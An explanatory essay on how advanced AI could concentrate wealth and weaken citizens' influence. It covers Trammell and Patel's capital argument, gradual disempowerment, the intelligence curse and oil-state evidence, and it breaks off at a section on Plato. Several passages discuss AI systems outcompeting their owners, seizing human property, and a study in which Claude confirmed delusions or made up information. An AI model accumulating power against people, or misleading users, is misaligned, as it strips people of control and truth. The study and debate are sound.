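Law and custom could have the same effect as customers' tastes. Korinek and Suh show that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people. Pay for such work might be very unequal, though, because millions of people can watch the same few athletes, while each care worker can look after only a few people at a time.

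### The American economy in late 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The number of jobs barely changed, and hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 160 million workers. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend.

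These figures show that AI had not caused mass unemployment. They are a weaker guide to its total effect on jobs, because a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and the count leaves out companies that simply stop recruiting. Reduced hiring may already be affecting young workers. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data mixed but notes that payroll records show early-career employment falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. 新智元 gives estimates that entry-level jobs in affected occupations fell by between 7.7% and 19% and starting pay by 4.2%, while senior staff held steady or gained.

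Productivity growth shows little sign of a transformation. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. In the economy Restrepo describes, output would grow at least as fast as compute. AI could still be making some firms far more productive without changing the national average much.

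Employees' share of income has changed more. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, so it is lower than most estimates of the labour share. It also cannot show how much of the decline is due to AI. By another official measure that Autor and Kausik cite, the labour share had already fallen from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Economists have also blamed globalisation, weaker unions, market power and an ageing population.

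A record low labor share also doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. If the share had been 50% a year earlier and output per hour then rose by 2.1%, hourly pay would still have risen by about 1.3%. But steady jobs and slowly rising pay are not strong evidence against a later collapse, because wages also rise slightly at first in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario.

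## Who would own the wealth

Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, and a worker can be an owner too. In the earlier example of a shrinking labour share, a hundred people earned $20 an hour each while computers produced another $198,000 an hour. If the hundred owned the computers equally, each would receive $2,000 an hour, of which 1% would be wages. If one of them owned all the computers, that person would receive $198,020 an hour and the other ninety-nine would still get $20.

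In the second case, output would fall by only about 1% if the ninety-nine stopped working and withdrew everything they own. They are economically inferior to one of their neighbours, not to the computers, which own nothing. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think advanced AI would lead to something like this case.

### Hammers and hands

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts the process, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. Hammers are less useful when there aren't enough hands to hold them, so as the rich accumulated capital,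 each unit of it earned less and wages rose.

Whether accumulating capital raises its owners' share of income depends on how fast the return falls. Suppose $1,000 of capital earns 10% a year, or $100. If its owners double it and the return drops to 4%, they earn only $80, while wages go up. Labour's share of income then rises, and capital is called a *gross complement* to labour. If the return drops only to 8%, the owners earn $160, and their share rises unless wages have grown by at least 60%. When accumulating capital raises its owners' share, capital is called a *gross substitute* for labour.

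Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change once machines can do everything people do, because robots would stay useful however many there were. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%. In a later note, they added that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages.

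### What Americans own

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. If everyone held their wealth in the same mixture of assets, and all income came from capital, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

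But people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help make robots, software or energy. The land under it isn't worth much either, since the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are more likely than houses to pay higher returns in an automated economy, but their ownership is far more unequal. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%, which gives a Gini coefficient above 0.9.

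Trammell and Patel also worried that the best investments would be closed to ordinary savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so small investors offer less for its shares than large investors, who can investigate. In a June 2026 podcast with Patel, Trammell was less worried. He guessed that investing would keep getting easier for most people, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon. Easier investing would help people who have savings, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

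### A century of saving

Large differences could develop even between people who start out equal. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One saves 90% of the income, so her fortune grows by 9% a year. The other saves half, so his grows by 5%. After a century, the ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{1.09}{1.05}\right)^{100} \approx 42$$

She now owns about 98% of their combined wealth. He isn't poor, since his fortune has grown to about 130 times its original size. He also spent more than she did for the first 43 years, but their economy now hardly depends on him.

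Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both saved 90% but he earned 8% instead of 10%, her fortune would be about five times his after a century. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, because good advice and access to some investments have fixed costs that take up a smaller share of a large fortune.

Differences like these have always existed, yet the descendants of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller don't own everything. In the podcast, Patel suggested that it was very hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy before there were index funds, which buy a small piece of every large company. Trammell added that heirs squandered fortunes and foundations gave them away. He and Patel expect both to happen less, because people can already set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the capital, and AI may make those trusts easier to enforce.

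Catching up would also become harder. Today, young people without an inheritance save part of their wages, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. If nearly all income came from capital, a child's prospects would depend mainly on how much the parents owned, how many children they had and how much they passed on. A family that spent its capital could hardly ever earn it back.

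Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their many workers much more productive. If factories needed no workers, investors would lose this reason to build them in poor countries, and each country's relative income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have.

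Trammell said such countries should both buy shares in the world economy and retrain workers, but he put buying shares first. A government could invest through a national fund or help its citizens buy shares. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who was also on the podcast, thought much would depend on whether AI turned out to be more like electricity or social media. Most of the gains from electricity went to the people and firms that used it, while the owners of social media platforms kept much of the profit. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, poor countries could share in the gains without owning the companies that make the models.

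### A tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In the example of the two fortunes, an annual tax of about 3.7% on the faster-growing one would keep them equal if its owner kept saving as before.

The proposed tax would be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she starts reinvesting all her returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes more than eight years before the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might when robots build robots, it takes about seven months. Factories that don't need workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space. Today's tax havens have small economies, so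 governments can put pressure on them, but a haven that attracted enough automated industry might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which for now is about 5% of income.

In January 2026, after readers objected that a capital tax discourages saving, Trammell and Patel added a note about a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. In standard theory, such a tax doesn't discourage saving, because money is taxed at the same rate whenever its owner spends it. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. Of the two people with equal fortunes, the one who spends more would pay more tax for the first 43 years, while the other became the richer of the two.

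Automation would also remove an old argument against redistribution, that high taxes discourage productive people from working. In a comment on his earlier essay about wages, Trammell wrote that full automation might even lead to so much redistribution that income inequality shrank. On the podcast, Imas preferred giving people shares instead of a regular payment, because people who live on government payments depend on whoever is in power. But it is hard to choose which shares to give, since today's leading AI company may be worthless in twenty years. Trammell suggested taxing broadly and using the money to buy shares for everyone, rather than seizing part of whichever companies were famous at the time.

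### What the tax might do to wages

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but thinks a share near 100% would require very special conditions. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital would have to grow without limit for its share to get that high. People add capital only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might therefore stop rising at 70% or 80%.

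Wages would then matter much more than Trammell and Patel suggest. But a capital share of 80% would still be about twice the historical maximum, and most income would go to the owners of capital. Albrecht's argument therefore makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but there would still be reason to worry about who owns the capital.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on 4% a year after tax and the government takes half of all income from capital, an investment must earn 8% before tax. Nobody will build a factory that would earn 6%. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. Applying the tax worldwide doesn't solve this, because savers can escape it by spending their money instead of investing it. He points out that the self-replicating, easily moved capital in Trammell and Patel's forecast is the kind that shrinks most when governments tax it.

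Trammell and Patel had already accepted that their tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today, but they thought it was worth it. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades when most people still live on wages, and for those decades his warning seems right. Once people had hardly any wages to lose, anyone without capital would gain from the revenue and lose almost nothing.

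### If there is plenty for everyone

In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asks why anyone would need to own the robots if AI could do every job. He reasons that everyone could then have everything, from food to any service they can imagine. He suspects Trammell and Patel's real concern is that some people would have more than others.

But even abundant goods have owners, so a person with no wages or capital gets food only if somebody gives it to her, however cheap it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* (2026) against people who would leave everything to markets. He thinks a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable, as long as people could still enforce it. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, and he fears inequality mainly because wealth can buy power.

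Thompson also expects people to keep earning money from one another. Like Noah Smith, he points out that workers replaced by machines have found new kinds of jobs. He thinks that even if robots did every existing job, "humans will still want humans" as performers, artists and companions.

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, takes this possibility seriously. He describes a consumer whose satisfaction is

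$$u(K,L) = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Here $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ is the quantity of goods that only people can provide, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can give this consumer up to ten times as much satisfaction as human ones, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and prices depend on the value of one more unit. If $L$ stays at 1, human goods take about 9% of spending when $K$ is 1, 52% when $K$ is 5 and 99% when $K$ is 10. In this example, labour ends up with nearly all the income because consumers already have nearly all the machine-made goods they want.

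Trammell still thinks it probably won't happen, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, people would spend all their extra money on singers. Their descendants bought cars and smartphones instead. No other company can sell Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals developed so many alternatives. Human performances also take time, and people at a concert would be missing an hour of increasingly impressive machine-made entertainment for every hour they spent there.

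Richer people's spending also has more influence on what the economy produces. People who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so over time they own the most and their preferences matter increasingly. Trammell thinks even two people competing to own more than each other could in principle push capital's share towards 100%. In the podcast, Imas objected that most rich people eventually want admiration, and that past tycoons built libraries. But he had no answer to the argument that a few exceptions might come to own nearly everything. Demand for human company could therefore keep many people in work, perhaps at good wages, but leave them with little of the wealth.

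### The fate of the landed aristocracy

All of this assumes that the owners are human. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with extraordinary abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel assume several things without defending them, including that people would remain the main holders of capital, make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by much cleverer minds, and have their property respected on any scale. Trammell and Patel present their essay as an exploration of what follows if Piketty's model comes to apply, rather than a complete forecast. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but their conclusion about the heirs of today's rich still depends on a premise they don't argue for.

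The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human ownership would fade even if nobody broke the law. He compares people with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was land, and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed ideally placed to profit from it, but within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no violent revolution.

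Millidge thinks landlords lost their position partly because the most profitable capital took new forms, such as factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms. A landlord who had invested across all the established businesses would still have missed most of that growth. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they didn't need to sell much of the business to outsiders.

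Landlords also knew too little to claim the gains through rent. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the land yielded beyond what he needed to live on, because they knew what a field could produce. They didn't know what a factory on the same field might earn, so they charged too little and the industrialist kept the difference. Millidge expects human investors to be in the same position with companies that AI systems run, since they would understand those companies even less than landlords understood factories.

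Small losses of this kind compound. If the existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they own half the economy after 69 rounds. If they lose half their share each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens in practice, they own about 0.1% after ten rounds. They may still get richer throughout. Millidge notes that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago, and he thinks people could live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

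This conflicts with Trammell and Patel's forecast that today's fortunes will become even more dominant. They agree that new entrepreneurs have often displaced old money, but they expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are machines, because a machine's profits belong to its owner. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people and could keep their profits. Millidge's comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that today's rich will remain the richest, but it doesn't show that machines would replace them, which would require AI systems to have some way to own property. Millidge recommends preventing the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people.

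### Property held by machines

Mowshowitz cites a proposal by Guive Assadi to give AI systems property rights, so that they have a stake in upholding the legal system. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems would then end up with all the capital, because they would be the best investors. He adds that they might eventually agree to confiscate human property while respecting one another's, as people have often done to wealthy groups that had lost power.

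AI systems could become wealthier than people without confiscating anything. Suppose they began with a hundredth as much capital as humans, earned the same 10% a year and reinvested all of it, while humans saved half their income. The AI systems would have as much capital as humans after about 99 years. Patel likewise suggested in the podcast that competition would favour whichever people, firms or machines invested the most in their own growth, and that an AI system with a preference for human-made goods probably wouldn't be among them. People would then be economically inferior to the machines themselves, rather than to the machines' owners.

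*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but AI systems would run it. The purpose is to make AI systems accountable even when many copies are running and it may be impossible to tell which of them caused harm. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager could choose to share with other systems. Since the A-corp would hold the money and compute its managers needed for their goals, they would have reason to avoid fines and to keep the certificate from untrustworthy systems.

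By law, every A-corp would have identifiable human owners, so its profits would still belong to people. This would prevent, at least formally, the kind of takeover Mowshowitz expects. But shareholders already have limited control over managers, who know the business far better and give it their full attention. Millidge expects managers' advantage to grow when they are AI systems that think faster and can coordinate with one another. The owner of an A-corp might be in much the same position as the ten-year-old heiress with her trustees, except that the owner would never become able to manage the money.

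## How citizens could lose influence over governments and institutions

The human owner of an AI-run company keeps the profits only as long as courts and officials enforce the owner's title. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that courts, governments and markets serve ordinary people partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, consumers and audiences. If machines filled those roles, the institutions might slowly stop serving people, even if nobody intended it. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of human influence as machines replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. It differs from a sudden seizure of power by machines or by a few people.

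### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or take a ministry to court. They also steer them without trying. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers has to be careful how it treats their families. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence explicit and the other kind implicit. They suspect that implicit influence has the greater effect, and that people overlook it because no society has ever had to do without it.

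Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability. Each firm or ministry replaces people because a machine is cheaper or better, and any that hold back fall behind the others. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. They therefore think that making individual AI systems obedient would be useful but would not prevent the loss.

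### The economy, culture and the state

Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most households have money to spend because somebody works. If wages shrank to a tiny share of income, firms would increasingly produce for other buyers, and strikes and boycotts would lose their force. People might also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but direct less and less of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

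The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always depended on people to keep and spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that practised celibacy, have almost died out. This limits harmful ideas only weakly, since some murderous ideologies lasted long enough to kill millions. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, an idea could spread no matter how badly it harmed its human followers.

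Machines have helped to spread a cultural pattern in one small case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was slight, and companies now usually train their models not to behave this way.

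The state depends on people for money, force and the application of law. If taxes on workers supply 60% of a government's revenue, a strike that halves workers' income cuts that revenue by 30%, but if those taxes supply only 4%, the same strike cuts it by 2%. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers know this, but automated forces might not refuse. With enough surveillance, a government might stop a protest before it began. Officials and judges now use their own judgment in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most of the law, citizens might be unable to use it without a machine's help.

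Citizens could lose influence over government even if elections continued. Politicians would still make decisions, but AI systems would draft the options, advise on them and carry them out, and reviewing the results would require more AI. Citizens could still contest decisions through formal procedures, but this would seldom change anything. This would come close to political subordination, even if crime fell and public services improved, which Kulveit and colleagues think could well happen.

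### How each loss speeds the others

These systems might not correct one another. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state leverage over people who had already lost their own. Similarly, a state that protected citizens from AI-made propaganda would have to decide what they could read. Giving voters more direct power would help only if nobody was manipulating their opinions.

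Companies that profit from replacing people would have more money for lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and banned its advertising, which shows that institutions can also correct the damage others cause. Losses of influence would keep reinforcing one another only if the institutions that might correct them weakened at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might happen because all of these institutions face the same incentive to replace people.

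"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people are losing to AI, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It also suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. The paper expects such limits to be stopgaps, because a country that gave up AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that didn't. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

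### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument but focuses on the incentives of governments and companies. Political scientists use the term *resource curse* when a country's mineral wealth seems to slow its growth or worsen its government. A ruler who can live on oil revenue has less reason to invest in the population, and Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces human labour to have the same effect everywhere.

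Many parents, for example, would still want human teachers for their children. But governments fund schools partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and this return would disappear if machines did the work instead. Schools could therefore lose the money to pay teachers even though parents still wanted them.

They also suggest a way to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their suppliers reached similar shares elsewhere, governments would have begun to depend on something other than their people's work.

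Drago and Laine also cite research on the metals used for ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. If military strength comes to depend on automated weapons, a small group could again dominate.

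### The evidence from oil states

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the link between oil and authoritarian rule with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Earlier work had mostly looked at the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so it could not separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross measured each country's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP, and controlled for other likely influences. He found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic.

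Ross examined three possible reasons why oil wealth might hinder democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, so the public makes fewer demands. They can also fund stronger internal security. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. All three reasons have counterparts in the argument about AI. The accepted definition of a *rentier state*, one that lives on such income, also requires that only a few people produce the income. Ross notes that farm exporters don't fit it, partly because farming needs many workers.

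The evidence that taxing people makes governments answer to them is weaker than Drago and Laine's comparison suggests. Ross cites research finding that the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. But he also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who saw little evidence that taxes in the region had led to demands for accountability. According to Waterbury, heavy taxation had caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy.

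Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. Suppose one country was a dictatorship both before and after it found oil, while its neighbour had no oil and was always a democracy. Comparing the two makes oil look harmful, even though it changed nothing. Haber and Menaldo therefore built much longer historical datasets. According to Andersen and Ross (2012) in *The Big Oil Change*, the data went back to 1800, and the statistical models allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. Haber and Menaldo tested whether a country became less democratic than it would otherwise have been as its resource income grew, and found no evidence of a resource curse.

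This method is better for separating cause from coincidence, but it covers the whole period since 1800, and many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies only around the 1970s. Before then, much of the oil money went to others, so it could hardly have freed these governments from their taxpayers. Ross's data cover the years when oil could have had this effect, but are more open to the objection about lasting differences between countries. Later studies have had mixed results, and the pattern varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning which found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

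Norway is the best-known exception. In Ross's table, mostly for 1995, its fuel exports came to 13.5% of GDP, which put it between Syria and Iran. Yet it is a stable democracy, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it discovered oil. It also had a capable bureaucracy with little corruption, working courts and critical newspapers. A 2019 study they cite found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

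That is encouraging for established democracies, and it weakens the comparison with oil. Much of the evidence for the curse concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, whereas the worry about AI is largely that existing democracies will decay. But Norway is an incomplete test, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and the country still needs its people as teachers, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do without its population to the extent Kulveit and colleagues imagine. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Drago and Laine expect AI to provide no such reason.

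Dictatorships can treat their people generously too. Drago and Laine cite research that most Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, built welfare states because they feared revolt. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez that proposes taxing the use of AI, asserts that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with that research. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would work as well on a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They add that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed. A citizen of such a state might be well off but have very little political influence.

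### What people hand over in conversation

People may also give up influence voluntarily by letting AI make their judgments for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

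They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Following advice or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself. Since a transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

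Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer still. But moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

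Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they had apparently adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because they leave out people who never noticed the harm or didn't come back to report it.

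Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed. Users approved of these conversations more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, and customers are unlikely to demand corrections to mistakes they haven't noticed.

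These findings have limited bearing on whole populations because they come from one company's product and from single conversations. They don't show whether anyone became less likely to vote, join a union or change their mind about a policy. The most common subjects were also private, such as what a partner was really feeling. A population can also lose influence without any such dependence, as when miners who think for themselves lose the leverage of a strike because the mine no longer needs them.

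Dependence would matter more politically if it pushed many people in the same direction. Suppose 100,000 voters follow a chatbot's advice on how to vote in a referendum. If it favors the same side with everyone, that side could gain up to 100,000 votes, whereas pushes in different directions would largely cancel out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that dependence could also reduce human influence through work. People using AI may outcompete people working without it, and if they mostly pass on what the AI produces, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody involved holds. The study shows that some people readily hand over their judgment and like the result, but it doesn't show that this is happening at work or in politics.

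### Votes, rights and better tools

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they turn out at elections. This counts against the view that influence depends on usefulness, and suggests that people who no longer worked could keep their influence through the vote. But it doesn't show that a whole population could do so. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who have retired parents. Governments also still need human officials and soldiers to carry out their orders, and these people generally accept that an election decides who gives the orders.

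Legal rights depend on somebody enforcing them against the government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated officials would obey whoever controlled them. In principle, though, automation could make rights more secure, because a police system built to reject unlawful orders could be less vulnerable to bribes and threats than a human officer. Whether it protected citizens would depend on who could change its instructions and whether a court could check them.

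AI can also make citizens better at using the powers they have. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could get help with an appeal, and a local newspaper could search thousands of pages of public contracts. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, as well as tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Drago and Laine hope that AI will help large groups coordinate, but expect it to replace workers before such tools and the institutions to use them are ready. Governments and large companies would have the same tools and usually more compute. Better tools would strengthen the influence people exert deliberately, but wouldn't make institutions depend on people again. That could still be enough to protect citizens' influence if they used the tools early to pass laws that were hard to reverse.

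### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat society as far too passive, and points out that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse. People whose jobs or freedoms are under threat usually react. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may organise more effectively than the Luddites did.

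Countries also differ. The European Union has strong traditions of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, and expects countries to take different paths, with conflict along the way. The expectation of very powerful AI could also provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". On this view, warnings about disempowerment might help prevent it.

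The critique makes it less plausible that citizens' influence would decline smoothly, but not necessarily that it would decline. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out. People who resist also get much of their power from being needed. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios because the studios wanted their scripts. A strike by people nobody needs to hire would have little effect, although they could still vote, protest or commit sabotage.

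Drago and Laine's argument is easier to defend as a description of a pressure than as a forecast. When a reader on the internet forum LessWrong called their scenario implausible, the reply under *The Intelligence Curse* described it as "a class of concerns" likely to be at work in many different futures. Stronger pressures could still outweigh this one. In a 2025 essay, the Oxford economist Carvalho treats AGI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

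A crisis might not help citizens regain control. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, defines *policy myopia* as the tendency to deal with visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden problems. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make this worse. Each emergency would use up money and expert staff that might have gone to prevention. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive, so officials would delegate more to AI and become less able to question it. The AI systems would keep pursuing the values people gave them years earlier, even after public opinion had changed.

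In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years. The simulated institutions don't yet exist, so these numbers illustrate the argument and aren't a forecast. Some crises do lead to lasting reforms, but the simulations don't settle Jedlička's main question, whether an angry public would change the rules before people's capacity to govern is lost.

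Sahoo's remedies are inefficient by design. They include constitutionally protected budgets for preventing long-term problems, which only a supermajority could change, and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions even when a machine could decide faster. Sahoo criticises other reforms for relying on skills that officials will have lost by the time they need them. These remedies would have the same problem if governments adopted them late. They would also be much easier to win while governments still depended on the people demanding them.

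## Whether being ruled well by a superior mind is still subordination

Citizens could lose their influence over government and still be governed well. Suppose a machine ran a country more wisely than any human government ever has and treated everyone kindly. If nobody could contest or reverse its decisions, its subjects would still be politically subordinate, however good those decisions were. Philosophers disagree about whether this subordination would give them grounds for complaint.

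### The case for a wiser ruler

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a city to a ship whose crew quarrel over who should steer. None of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato thought governing was a skill, like navigation, and should be left to those who had mastered it. He wanted the city to choose its rulers, the guardians, for their ability and educate them for decades. It would also forbid them private property, so that they would have no reason to rule for their own benefit.

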